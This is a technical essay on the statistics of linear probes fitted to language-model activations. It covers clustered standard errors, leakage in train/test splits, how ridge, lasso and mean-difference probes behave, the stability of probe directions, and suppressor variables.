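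These omitted features are a natural source of the error correlation within documents, since all the tokens of a document share its topic. In the extreme case where the data contain $m$ exact copies of every text, both intraclass correlations are 1 and the design effect is $m$, so the extra copies add no information.

In a decoding probe, true noise can only come from the labels, for example from raters who disagree. If a fixed rule assigns the labels, and texts with different labels never have the same activation, the label is an exact function of the activation, so the entire residual is misfit.

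Misfit also makes the weights depend on which predictor values a sample happens to include, which is why the VIF formula gives only a lower bound on their variance. Sharma and colleagues separate the two sources of variance with a general identity:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{w}_j) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{w}_j \mid X)\big]}_{\text{the VIF formula}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{w}_j \mid X]\big)}_{\text{misfit}}$$

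The first term is the variance the weight would have if every sample contained the same predictor values and only $\varepsilon$ changed. The second term is zero if the true relation is linear.

For large samples of independent rows with standardized predictors, the results of Buja and colleagues imply that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{w}_j) \approx \frac{\mathrm{VIF}_j}{n}\Big(\big\langle \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon \mid x)\big\rangle_j + \big\langle \eta(x)^2\big\rangle_j\Big)$$

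The angle brackets denote an average that weights each example by $\tilde{x}_j^2$. Collinearity therefore inflates both terms, but the textbook formula contains only the first. Software partly corrects for this by estimating $\sigma^2$ from the residuals, which include the misfit. But that estimate weights all examples equally, so the correction is inaccurate if the misfit is largest where the residualized predictor is large.

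For example, suppose an activation coordinate $y$ depends only on a standardized, normally distributed politeness score $z$, through the relation $y = z + 0.5(z^2-1)$. The best linear weight is 1. Because the relation has no noise, the estimated weight would have zero variance if the predictor values were fixed. In repeated samples of 200 texts, its standard error is about 0.11, but software would report about 0.05.

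Misfit and unequal noise can also make the usual standard error too large. Buja and colleagues regressed homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six features of each tract. Standard errors that allow for misfit ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the usual ones. With these standard errors, the ratio of the weight to its standard error for the share of industrial land fell from 2.8 to 1.5. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), extends the two-part variance to other kinds of regression, so it also applies to logistic probes.

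### Standard errors for grouped rows

A *cluster-robust* standard error accounts for the design effect without an estimate of $\rho_e$. For one weight it is the square root of

$$\frac{\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i \in g} \tilde{x}_{ij}\,\hat{e}_i\Big)^2}{\Big(\sum_i \tilde{x}_{ij}^2\Big)^2}$$

where $\hat{e}_i$ is the residual of row $i$ and $g$ runs over the groups. To compute it, multiply the residualized predictor by the residual in each row, add up the products within each group, and then square the totals. If the errors in a document push the weight in the same direction, its total is large. If they cancel, it is small. The formula allows any pattern of correlation within groups, along with misfit and unequal variances, but it does assume that different groups are independent. Software usually adds a small correction for the number of groups and predictors.

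Another option is to resample whole groups. With 200 documents, this means drawing 200 with replacement, keeping all their tokens, refitting the probe, and repeating the process many times. The standard deviation of a weight across the refits estimates its standard error. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies this method to probe accuracy, resampling questions rather than answers because several answers to the same question are not independent.

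Grouped resampling makes little difference if most groups contain only one relevant row. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, tested probes for claims in which a language model had replaced a date in a biography with one it had memorized. The 67 positive examples came from 63 people's biographies. For one of these probes, resampling people instead of rows changed the 95% interval for the score only from 0.863–0.940 to 0.866–0.939.

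Some data need grouping in two ways at once, for example by document and by word. MacKinnon and colleagues add the variances from grouping by document and by word, then subtract the variance from grouping by document-word combinations, which would otherwise count twice. The estimate can be negative in small samples. MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, describes a simple safeguard of computing the standard error for each grouping alone and for both together, then reporting the largest.

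Subtracting each document's mean from every variable removes the shared error only if the document affects all its tokens equally. It also removes document-level features, so a probe can't estimate their weights.

### Too few groups

These methods all estimate the variation between groups from the groups in the sample. With eleven sentence frames, the sum in the cluster-robust formula has only eleven terms, however many sentences each frame produces. With so few terms, standard errors are often too small, so confidence intervals miss the true weight more often than they should.

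Cameron and Miller say that "few" can mean from fewer than 20 to fewer than 50 groups, even when all are the same size. A well-known econometrics textbook mentions 42 groups as enough, which MacKinnon calls "a severe over-simplification" because reliability also depends on how much the groups differ. In his example, 19 groups have 500 rows each. A twentieth group with 10 rows does little harm, but one with 10,000 rows makes every method unreliable because it holds more than half the data.

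To check for this, a researcher can compute each group's share of $\sum_i \tilde{x}_{ij}^2$, its *partial leverage* for weight $j$. Twenty equal groups would have 5% each. If a feature appears in only three of 200 documents, those three might have nearly all the leverage, and the feature's weight is then estimated from little more than three independent observations.

Two adjustments help when the number of groups is moderate, though neither works in every case. The cluster jackknife leaves out one group at a time, refits the regression and computes the standard error from the changes in the weights. In simulations by MacKinnon and colleagues, it was more reliable than the common cluster-robust formula. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps the predictors as they are and randomly reverses the sign of each group's contribution to the estimation error. It often works better than resampling whole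 groups, which can produce samples of very different sizes.

Wide activations can also make joint tests on many coordinates meaningless. A cluster-robust covariance matrix for 4,096 weights is a sum of one term per group, so if the groups are 200 documents, its rank is at most 200. The estimated variance is then exactly zero for thousands of combinations of weights.

Grouping rows too finely splits related rows across groups and understates the standard error, while grouping them too coarsely leaves too few groups. MacKinnon and colleagues mention a cautious rule of using the level that gives the largest standard error. They also advise against grouping below the level at which the predictor of interest was assigned. For example, if a researcher makes some templates polite and others blunt, all rows from the same template should be in the same group.

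### Splits that keep groups together

Grouping also distorts accuracy on held-out rows. If a researcher splits rows into training and test sets at random, rows closely related to the test rows end up in training, and a probe can score well by memorizing them. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found this in a control experiment. A probe trained to distinguish two models, which had themselves been trained on random splits of unrelated data, scored close to a perfect 1.0. Some activation vectors had exact copies on both sides of the probe's train-test split. Keeping all copies of a vector on the same side removed the leak.

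Several studies have compared both kinds of split. *Learning to Read Out* kept all forms of a word together. Yen trained a probe on pairs of prompts in which only one prompt's text contradicted the model's memory. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) corrected an earlier version of the work, which had probed a language model to predict which of two replies a person preferred. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) probed for errors in worked solutions and kept all variants of a problem together.

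| Probe | Measure | Split by row | Split by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Read Out*, median category | Balanced accuracy | 0.874 | 0.841 |
| Kirin, difference between two replies | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.615 |
| Kirin, one reply at a time | Accuracy | 0.218 | 0.549 |
| Yen, layer 8 | Accuracy | 0.244 | 0.56 |
| *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Qwen2.5-3B | Ranking score (AUC) | 0.995 | 0.996 |

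Other settings also changed between Kirin's versions, so the split may not account for the whole difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, grouping changed the score by at most 0.003 in each of five models. These probes were nearly perfect on unfamiliar problems, so a leak could add little to their scores.

A leak can also be present without explaining a result. *PRISM* (2026) audited a test-awareness probe that Abdelnabi and Salem published in 2025. Using a split rebuilt from the released code, it found that 676 of 1,370 test examples had their matched partner in the training set, and 194 of the 685 positive ones appeared there word for word. But removing both leaks lowered the score of a classifier given only the words of each sentence from 96.5% to just 96.0%. The audit did not refit the activation probe, so how much the leaks raised that probe's score is unknown.

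Splitting by group is harder when a row belongs to several groups. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) probed for relations between two words, such as "leg" being part of "body". It divided the words into training and test sets and discarded every pair with one word in each set. If words are paired at random and 80% of them are training words, this discards 32% of the pairs.

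The choice of groups also matters. The bias study kept each of its 340 contexts on one side of the split, but different contexts share sentence frames, so frames from the training set could still appear in the test set. Holding out whole frames would be stricter. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) went further and held out entire collections of texts by language learners. Within a collection, the exam topic often correlates with the writer's proficiency, so a probe can predict proficiency from the topic instead of from language skill.

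A leaky split can affect the weights as well as the reported accuracy. Researchers often use held-out accuracy to choose the layer or the strength of a penalty on large weights. If memorizing near-copies improves that accuracy, they may choose a penalty that is too weak and get noisier weights. *Learning to Read Out* therefore also kept forms of the same word together when choosing the penalty.

### Why test accuracy can fall below chance

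Two entries in the table are far below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. In both cases, each row had a near-copy with the opposite label. A probe that memorizes one copy during training will give the other copy the same label, which is wrong. Suppose a dataset consists entirely of such pairs and a random 80% of the rows go into training. About 80% of the test rows then have their partner in training. A probe that copied the partner's label would get all of these wrong and about half of the rest right, for an accuracy of about 10%.

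Even without matched pairs, splitting a small, balanced set without replacement links the two parts, because a label that is overrepresented in training must be underrepresented in the test set. Suppose a set has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and a random eight are used for training. If both test statements are true, training contains three true statements and five false ones, so a probe that detects only the word "India" learns to answer "false" and gets both test statements wrong. If both are false, it learns to answer "true" and again gets both wrong. If there is one of each, the training labels are tied and the probe gets one right on average. Over all possible splits, its expected accuracy is 28%.

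The expected accuracy would be about 42% with 100 statements about India, half of them true, and about 47% with 1,000. Having many rows in total therefore doesn't prevent below-chance accuracy if the dataset consists of many small, balanced groups.

This probably explains why some linear probes scored below 50% on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled parameters, although a probe with nothing to learn should score about 50%. The copy was a control in experiments on whether linear probes can find the exclusive-or of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. The data were 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones, split 80:20 at random.

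Drawing the training and test sets independently, with replacement, removes the dependence between their label counts, but the same statement can then appear in both. Holding out every statement about a country avoids both problems. Whatever the probe has learned about the word "India" then doesn't apply to the test set.

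## What regularized and mean-difference probes do to the weights

The formulas so far describe plain least squares and unpenalized logistic regression. Most published probes add a penalty on large weights, or skip regression and subtract one class's average activation from the other's. Both methods make the weights vary less from sample to sample. But with only two correlated predictors, such as politeness and formality, neither method changes which one ranks first in a given sample, so they won't correct a wrong ranking.

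### Why most probes need a penalty

An unpenalized logistic probe has no finite best weights when a weighted sum of the coordinates separates the classes perfectly. A text one unit on the correct side of the boundary adds 0.31 to the loss. Multiplying all the weights by ten reduces this to about 0.00005, and every other text's contribution shrinks too. The fitting algorithm therefore keeps enlarging the weights until it reaches its iteration limit or tolerance, and their final size depends on when it stops.

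Cover's threshold of two texts per coordinate applies to balanced labels that are unrelated to the activations. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the threshold for labels that depend on the predictors, assuming the predictors are normally distributed. The stronger the relation, the more texts per coordinate it takes to make the classes inseparable, and this number grows without limit as the relation becomes perfect. Unequal classes also raise the threshold. If 90% of the labels are "yes" and the predictors are uninformative, the classes become separable below about 3.9 texts per coordinate, or about 16,000 texts for 4,096 coordinates. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of distributions.

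Collinearity does not affect this threshold. An invertible change of coordinates can make correlated predictors uncorrelated, and if a weighted sum separates the classes before the change, a corresponding one separates them afterwards. Separability and variance inflation are therefore distinct problems, although a penalty affects both.

Real activations are often separable. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to six datasets of human-written text at 28 layers each. The classifiers made no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. Adding a penalty on the squared weights guarantees a finite solution, because beyond some point increasing the weights raises the penalty more than it reduces the classification loss.

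### The variance of a ridge weight

For standardized predictors, ridge regression minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i^\top w)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j^2$$

The second term is the *ridge penalty*, and α is its strength. (Software may scale it differently. In scikit-learn's linear ridge regression, the equivalent setting is $n\alpha$, so an α of 0.1 with 200 texts corresponds to 20.) If $C = X^\top X/n$ is the correlation matrix of the predictors, the solution is

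$$\hat{w} = (C + \alpha I)^{-1}\,\frac{X^\top y}{n}$$

With independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the weights have the covariance matrix

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{w} \mid X) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(C+\alpha I)^{-1}\,C\,(C+\alpha I)^{-1}$$

The diagonal of the matrix product takes the place of the VIF. In terms of the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $C$,

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j(\alpha) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} u_{jk}^2\,\frac{\lambda_k}{(\lambda_k+\alpha)^2}$$

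With α = 0 this is the ordinary VIF. With any positive α it has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the data:

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j(\alpha) \le \frac{1}{4\alpha}$$

Each fraction in the sum is at most $1/(4\alpha)$, because $(\lambda+\alpha)^2 - 4\alpha\lambda = (\lambda-\alpha)^2$ is never negative. The squared entries $u_{jk}^2$ add up to 1 for each predictor, so the sum is a weighted average of these fractions and is also at most $1/(4\alpha)$.

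An α of 0.025 therefore keeps every VIF at or below 10, and an α of 0.1 keeps it at or below 2.5. In the superconductor data, these limits hold even for the atomic radius feature, whose ordinary VIF is about 10,000. Sharma and colleagues computed the largest VIF at many values of α for the superconductor data, the glass data and several other datasets, including ones on wine quality and household energy use. In all of them, the largest VIF was close to the limit over a wide middle range of α.

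A low ridge VIF is weaker evidence of stability than a low ordinary VIF, because shrinking all the weights also lowers the ridge VIF. For example, a predictor that is uncorrelated with the others has a ridge VIF of $1/(1+\alpha)^2$, which is 0.25 at α = 1. The variance of its weight falls to a quarter only because the penalty halves the weight.

Ridge is equivalent to least squares with added rows of invented data, which *Elliptical Insights* (2013) describes as having uncorrelated predictors and a target that is always zero. For 200 texts and an α of 0.1, this adds 20 invented texts. Real texts in which politeness and formality vary independently would best distinguish their weights, but the invented texts only pull both weights, and the difference between them, towards zero.

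### Politeness and formality under ridge

At a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 for the sum of the two features and 0.1 for their difference. Ridge multiplies the least-squares component along each eigenvector by $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it multiplies the sum of the two weights by 0.95 and their difference by 0.5. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes ridge as shrinking "poorly determined combinations of features", which here means the difference.

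| | Least squares | Ridge, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| VIF | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Expected weight of politeness | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Expected weight of formality | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Expected difference | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Standard error of the difference, 200 texts | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Chance of the wrong order, 200 texts | 38% | 38% |

Ridge reduces the VIF by more than two thirds but doesn't change the chance of ranking the features wrongly. In every sample, the difference between the two ridge weights is exactly half the difference between the least-squares weights, so it has the same sign. The order by absolute weight doesn't change either, because it depends on the sign of $(w_1+w_2)(w_1-w_2)$, and ridge multiplies both factors by positive numbers. Ridge preserves both orderings for any α and any correlation short of perfect, as long as both predictors are standardized in the sample.

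Ridge does improve the weights in another sense. With 200 texts, the expected squared distance between the estimated and true weight vectors falls from 0.053 to 0.016. Most of what remains is variance, which shrinks as the sample grows. The rest is squared bias, for which *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a formula that, in the notation used here, is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{\alpha^2\,\gamma_k^2}{(\lambda_k+\alpha)^2}$$

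where $\gamma_k$ is the component of the true weight vector along eigenvector $k$. In the example it is 0.0016 at any sample size. If α stays at 0.1, least squares is therefore closer to the true weights on average once there are more than about 4,800 texts.

The bias also invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. With 8,000 texts, the ridge difference averages 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025. A 95% interval built from an estimate and its standard error contains the true difference of 0.10 only about half the time. Resampling the texts doesn't help, because every refit has nearly the same bias.

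### How ridge can change a ranking of three or more predictors

With more than two predictors, ridge can change the order of the weights because it shrinks some more than others. Suppose the regression includes a third standardized feature, humour, which is uncorrelated with politeness and formality and has a true weight of 0.22. With unlimited data, least squares gives humour a larger weight (0.22) than formality (0.20). Ridge with α = 0.1 reverses that order. It reduces humour's weight to 0.20 but raises formality's to 0.21, because it shifts some of politeness's weight to formality.

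The ranking changes at an α of roughly 0.05, and the penalty raises the expected squared error by only about 0.1%, so a researcher could not detect the change from the probe's accuracy. As α grows further, the weights become proportional to each feature's own covariance with the target, as if the target were regressed on each feature separately. *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008) plots ridge weights against the penalty for a real dataset and notes that the weights of the most strongly correlated predictors change the most.

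For this reason, Sharma and colleagues argue that the α that predicts best isn't necessarily the best for interpretation. In their two physics datasets, an α of 0.1 predicted well and removed most of the sign changes between similar features. Most weights then had the same sign as their feature's individual correlation with the target. This agreement makes the weights look more plausible, but a strong penalty would produce it whether or not the signs are correct. Sharma and colleagues find no basis for choosing a single α for reading the weights.

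If there are more coordinates than texts, even a tiny penalty leaves a large bias. As *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models* (2012) explains, ridge then estimates only the projection of the true weight vector onto the directions that the training rows span. With 2,000 texts and 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, this projection keeps about half of the true vector's squared length on average. The training texts contain no information about the other half, which ridge sets to zero. The limit of $1/(4\alpha)$ still applies, so every weight can have a low ridge VIF although that half is missing.

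### Lasso and elastic net

The lasso is least squares with an L1 penalty. When two predictors have positive weights, it subtracts $\alpha/(1+r)$ from each weight until the smaller one reaches zero. The elastic net uses both the L1 and L2 penalties. The next table shows the weights from each method for the two researchers' samples in the first example, assuming the features correlate at exactly 0.9 in both samples. Each cell gives the weight of politeness, then that of formality.

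| Method | First researcher | Second researcher | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.20 |
| Ridge, α = 0.1 | 0.34, 0.14 | 0.16, 0.31 | 0.26, 0.21 |
| Lasso, α = 0.2 | 0.30, 0 | 0, 0.29 | 0.19, 0.09 |
| Elastic net, both penalties | 0.24, 0.04 | 0.06, 0.21 | 0.16, 0.11 |
| Each feature alone | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.46, 0.49 | 0.48, 0.47 |

None of these methods resolves the two researchers' disagreement. Ridge makes it look smaller, and regressing on each feature alone nearly hides it. The lasso makes it look larger, because the first researcher would report that only politeness matters and the second that only formality does. With unlimited data, the same lasso penalty would keep both features.

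A zero weight from a lasso probe is weak evidence that a coordinate is irrelevant, because the lasso may have kept a correlated coordinate instead. The hallucination probes that Cavus and colleagues refitted had an L1 penalty, which probably helps explain why the refits selected such different neurons. *Are we far from correctly inferring gene interaction networks with Lasso?* (2015) notes that ridge keeps strongly correlated predictors together and usually has a lower mean squared error than the lasso when predictors are collinear.

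The elastic net spreads weight over correlated predictors only if its ridge part is large enough. Practitioners who probe sparse-autoencoder dictionaries with it often set the mix of penalties by cross-validation. In one such probe, for text about AI and computers, this resulted in a pure L1 penalty, which made the elastic net a lasso. The probe kept 82 of about 16,000 dictionary entries, and the weights of those 82 can't show which unselected entries would have worked equally well.

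### The difference of class means

For a yes-or-no feature, the simplest direction is the average activation of the "yes" texts minus that of the "no" texts:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no}}$$

Each entry of $d$ depends on only one coordinate. If that coordinate has variance $s_j^2$ within each class, its entry has variance $s_j^2(1/n_{\text{yes}} + 1/n_{\text{no}})$. This formula has no VIF because the method does not separate one coordinate's contribution from another's. A least-squares probe for the same labels points along $\Sigma^{-1}d$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects for correlations among the coordinates but also inflates the variance of the weights.

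For standardized coordinates, the ridge probe turns towards the difference of class means as α grows, because $C+\alpha I$ becomes nearly proportional to the identity matrix. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a different one-parameter family of directions to connect a probe's direction to the mean difference. It calls the probe's direction a "filter", from which a concept is easiest to read, and the mean difference a "pattern", along which activations move when the concept changes. On the Waterbirds pictures, its results improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter towards the pattern.

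Holstege and colleagues had found that whitening, which moves the weights from the mean difference towards the filter, helped on the same pictures. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Holstege and colleagues judged their probes by how well they classified pictures, while the later paper's goal was to find a direction that specifies a concept.

A mean difference is stable partly because it doesn't separate correlated features. It equals the coefficients from regressing the activations on one label at a time, so it has the same omitted-variable bias.

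Ignoring the correlations can also make a direction much worse at classifying. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared methods on a range of concepts with 400 training examples and 2,048 to 2,560 coordinates. The methods did about equally well in most cases, but for threat severity, causation and authorization, logistic probes ranked held-out examples at least as well as they did for the average concept, while the mean difference did noticeably worse. These concepts could therefore be read out linearly, but the difference between the class averages was not a good direction for doing so.

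Logistic and mean-difference probes find more similar directions when the classes are far apart. For compassion, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured a cosine similarity between the two directions of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty in the Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80.

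### Stability when refits share data

*Directional stability* is the cosine similarity between weight vectors of probes fitted to different samples. Gao and colleagues measured it for five methods. Their own, RAPTOR, is a logistic probe with a ridge penalty tuned on validation texts for each layer and dataset. The other four include the same probe with a fixed penalty and the difference of class means. In each of 18 settings (three models by six datasets), they refitted each direction 20 times at every layer, each time on a random 80% of the training data. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of refits and over layers.

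| Direction | Median stability, 18 settings | Mean accuracy, all layers | Mean accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned ridge | 0.90 | 81.9% | 86.6% |
| Fixed ridge | 0.81 | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Difference of class means | 0.99 | 74.7% | 82.7% |

The accuracy figures cover six models rather than three. Tuning made the probe more stable in 15 of the 18 settings. The candidate penalties ranged from a hundredth to 10,000 times the strength of the fixed penalty. When several were equally accurate on the validation texts, the procedure kept the strongest, which favours stability as well as simplicity. The mean difference was the most stable direction and the least accurate. Its lower accuracy may come partly from the threshold, which Gao and colleagues placed halfway between the class means without adjusting it to the data.

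These stability scores would be lower for fresh samples. Two refits that each keep a random 80% of the rows have, on average, 80% of their own rows in common. For class means, the sampling errors of the two refits therefore correlate at 0.8, so even a direction made entirely of noise would score about 0.8. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between such refits, fresh samples of the same size would agree at about

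$$\frac{c - 0.8}{0.2}$$

A mean difference that scores 0.99 would agree with one from a fresh sample at about 0.95. At 0.93, the lowest mean-difference score in any of the 18 settings, the agreement would be only about 0.65. The formula isn't exact for logistic weights, which are not simple averages over rows, and some of them scored below 0.8. For the tuned probe, which scored 0.90, it gives a rough estimate of 0.50.

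The same caution applies to cross-validation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the five versions of each probe from a five-fold split, where any two versions share three quarters of their training questions. It reports that the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 for the difference of class means.

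Gao and colleagues also derived a theory of ridge logistic probes, for normally distributed activations with uncorrelated coordinates. It splits the weight vector into a part along the true direction, of length $a$, and a perpendicular part made of noise, of length $s$. Two probes fitted to independent samples then have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+s^2}$$

A probe with a cosine of 0.9 to the true direction would therefore have a cosine of 0.81 with another such probe. In this theory, for a given penalty and signal strength, accuracy depends on the ratio of examples to coordinates rather than on either number alone. To test this, Gao and colleagues varied the number of examples for 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. Predicted and actual accuracy had a median correlation of 0.90, though they had chosen the penalty for each combination to make the predictions fit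 best. They also kept the number of coordinates fixed within each combination, so the test confirms the effect of adding examples but can't show that accuracy depends on the ratio.

### Stability on fresh samples

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured agreement without any overlap. They collected pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They used ten topics to choose a layer and repeatedly divided the other fifteen into two halves, keeping each topic in one half. The results for Gemma 4 E4B, using the activation at the last token, were:

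| Language | Probe accuracy | Agreement of class-mean differences | Agreement of logistic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Hausa | 81% | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Yoruba | 68% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Even the perfectly accurate English probe had weights that agreed at only 0.68 between the two halves of the data. Across the 23 combinations of model, language and extraction method where the comparison was possible, median agreement was 0.52 for mean differences and 0.18 for logistic weights, and it was higher for mean differences in every combination. Each half had only 28 or 32 pairs of messages, so larger samples would agree better. The comparison also favours the mean difference, because Said and colleagues chose the layers where it was most stable and didn't tune the logistic penalty.

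A direction can have high agreement without representing the intended feature. In AfroLlama, another of the models, the steadiest mean-difference direction for Yoruba sentiment had an agreement of 0.94 on the topics used to choose a layer. But this direction, computed from activations averaged over all tokens, also had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones. Said and colleagues therefore excluded layers where the sentiment direction overlapped too much with the length direction.

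### Concept activation vectors and the number of examples

Image researchers often get a concept vector from a probe that separates pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from randomly chosen pictures. They call it a *concept activation vector*. Random pictures are usually much more plentiful than pictures of the concept. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied how much the vector depends on the random pictures. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a vector from penalized logistic regression falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. They obtained similar results for support vector machines and differences of class means.

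Their experiments covered images, tables, text, and models that combine images with text. They computed 50 vectors for each $N$ from 10 to 300, and the total variance over coordinates fell roughly as predicted as $N$ grew. On the tabular data, the difference of class means varied least for a given amount of computing time. They recommend using it with as many random examples as possible to anyone who needs a stable direction.

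The proof holds the concept examples fixed, so this variance leaves out the effect of choosing different ones. For a difference of class means, if both classes are equally variable, the total variance is proportional to $1/n + 1/N$, where $n$ is the number of concept examples and $N$ is the number of random ones. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a concept in Broden, a widely used image collection, has 50 examples on average. With 50 concept examples and 300 random ones, the concept examples account for 86% of the variance, so adding more random images could reduce it by at most 14%.

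Extra negative examples can still improve a probe's accuracy. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested probes for spam and dishonesty with one to ten positive examples. On average, probes trained with many negative examples did better than those trained on balanced sets with the same number of positives.

Conclusions drawn from a stable vector can still be unstable. Researchers commonly use a concept activation vector to compute a TCAV score, the share of pictures in a class, such as zebras, for which a small step along the vector would raise the network's score for that class. A value near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most of their settings the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as $N$ grew, even though the vector kept getting steadier. They attribute this to pictures for which a step along the vector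 has almost no effect. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each effect, and for these pictures tiny changes in the vector flip that sign.

Their remedy is to divide the random examples into several sets, compute a score from each and average the scores. With $s$ independent sets, the variance of the average falls as $1/s$. However, each vector then comes from fewer examples and is noisier. This noise makes the signs more random, so the averaged score can be stable but still too close to 0.5.

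## What a precisely estimated weight still fails to show

With enough independent texts, the standard errors of the weights become practically zero, and a second researcher using different texts from the same source would get nearly the same weights. These weights can still be a poor guide to importance, because even an exact least-squares weight describes only how the prediction changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, which is much narrower than how much the feature matters.

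### Partial and marginal association

The *marginal* association between politeness and the target is their ordinary correlation over all texts. A weight measures a *partial* association, the relation that remains among texts of equal formality. For standardized variables, Sharma and colleagues connect the two with the formula

$$w = C^{-1}\rho$$

where $C$ is the correlation matrix of the predictors and $\rho$ lists each predictor's marginal correlation with the target. For two features this becomes

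$$w_1 = \frac{\rho_1 - r\rho_2}{1-r^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\rho_2 - r\rho_1}{1-r^2}$$

The weight of politeness is therefore negative whenever $\rho_1$ is smaller than $r\rho_2$, even if politeness and the target are positively correlated. Suppose the target correlates at 0.50 with politeness and at 0.52 with formality. The weights then depend on how strongly the two features correlate with each other:

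| Correlation $r$ | Weight of politeness | Weight of formality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.97 | −0.07 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | −0.74 | 1.26 |

In the last row, the features are near-duplicates with almost the same correlation with the target, yet their weights are large and have opposite signs. The prediction equals 0.26 times the sum of the two scores, plus the amount by which formality exceeds politeness. The negative weight on politeness correctly describes this small gap between the scores, but it doesn't mean that polite texts have lower target values, since the marginal correlation is still 0.50. For this reason, opposite signs like those in the physics data can persist at any sample size.

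A marginal correlation can also have a surprising sign. In the glass data, particles in denser surroundings (those with more particles nearby) tended to move further. Sharma and colleagues suspect that this comes from local variation in the mix of small and large particles. So when a weight and its marginal correlation have opposite signs, the correlation may be the misleading one.

A weight describes the comparison between equally formal texts that differ in politeness by one standard deviation, and such pairs may also be very rare in the data. If both scores are normally distributed and uncorrelated, about 48% of pairs of equally formal texts differ in politeness by at least that much. At a correlation of 0.9 the share is about 10%, and at 0.99 it is less than one in a million. When such pairs are this rare, the weight is extrapolated from much smaller differences, assuming the relation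 stays linear.

Holding one predictor constant can also change what the other one means. If a probe includes both the number of words and the number of characters in a text, more words with the same number of characters means shorter words. The weight on word count then mostly describes word length.

### Suppression

A predictor can have a large weight with no marginal association at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first picks up a signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

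$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Suppose the first channel, $x_1$, is the signal plus an uncorrelated disturbance, and the second, $x_2$, is the disturbance alone. The signal is exactly $x_1 - x_2$, so the best weights are 1 and −1, even though the second channel contains none of the signal. If the disturbance has nine times the variance of the signal, the first channel alone explains 10% of the signal's variance, and the two together explain all of it. Standardizing the channels doesn't help, since the weights become 3.2 and −3.0, which are still nearly equal in size.

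Statisticians call a predictor like $x_2$ a *suppressor*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need age to determine whether someone's blood pressure is unusual. Similarly, one coordinate of an activation might reflect both politeness and text length while another reflects only length. A politeness probe would use the second coordinate to subtract length from the first.

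Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the size of the suppressor's weight for a yes-or-no label. Let the noise in the informative and the uninformative predictor have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier then has

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The uninformative predictor can therefore get the larger weight, with either sign. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the uninformative channel's weight is positive and twice as large as the informative channel's. Much of this difference comes from scale, because the uninformative channel varies much less. After standardization, its weight is about 43% of the informative channel's, still far from zero.

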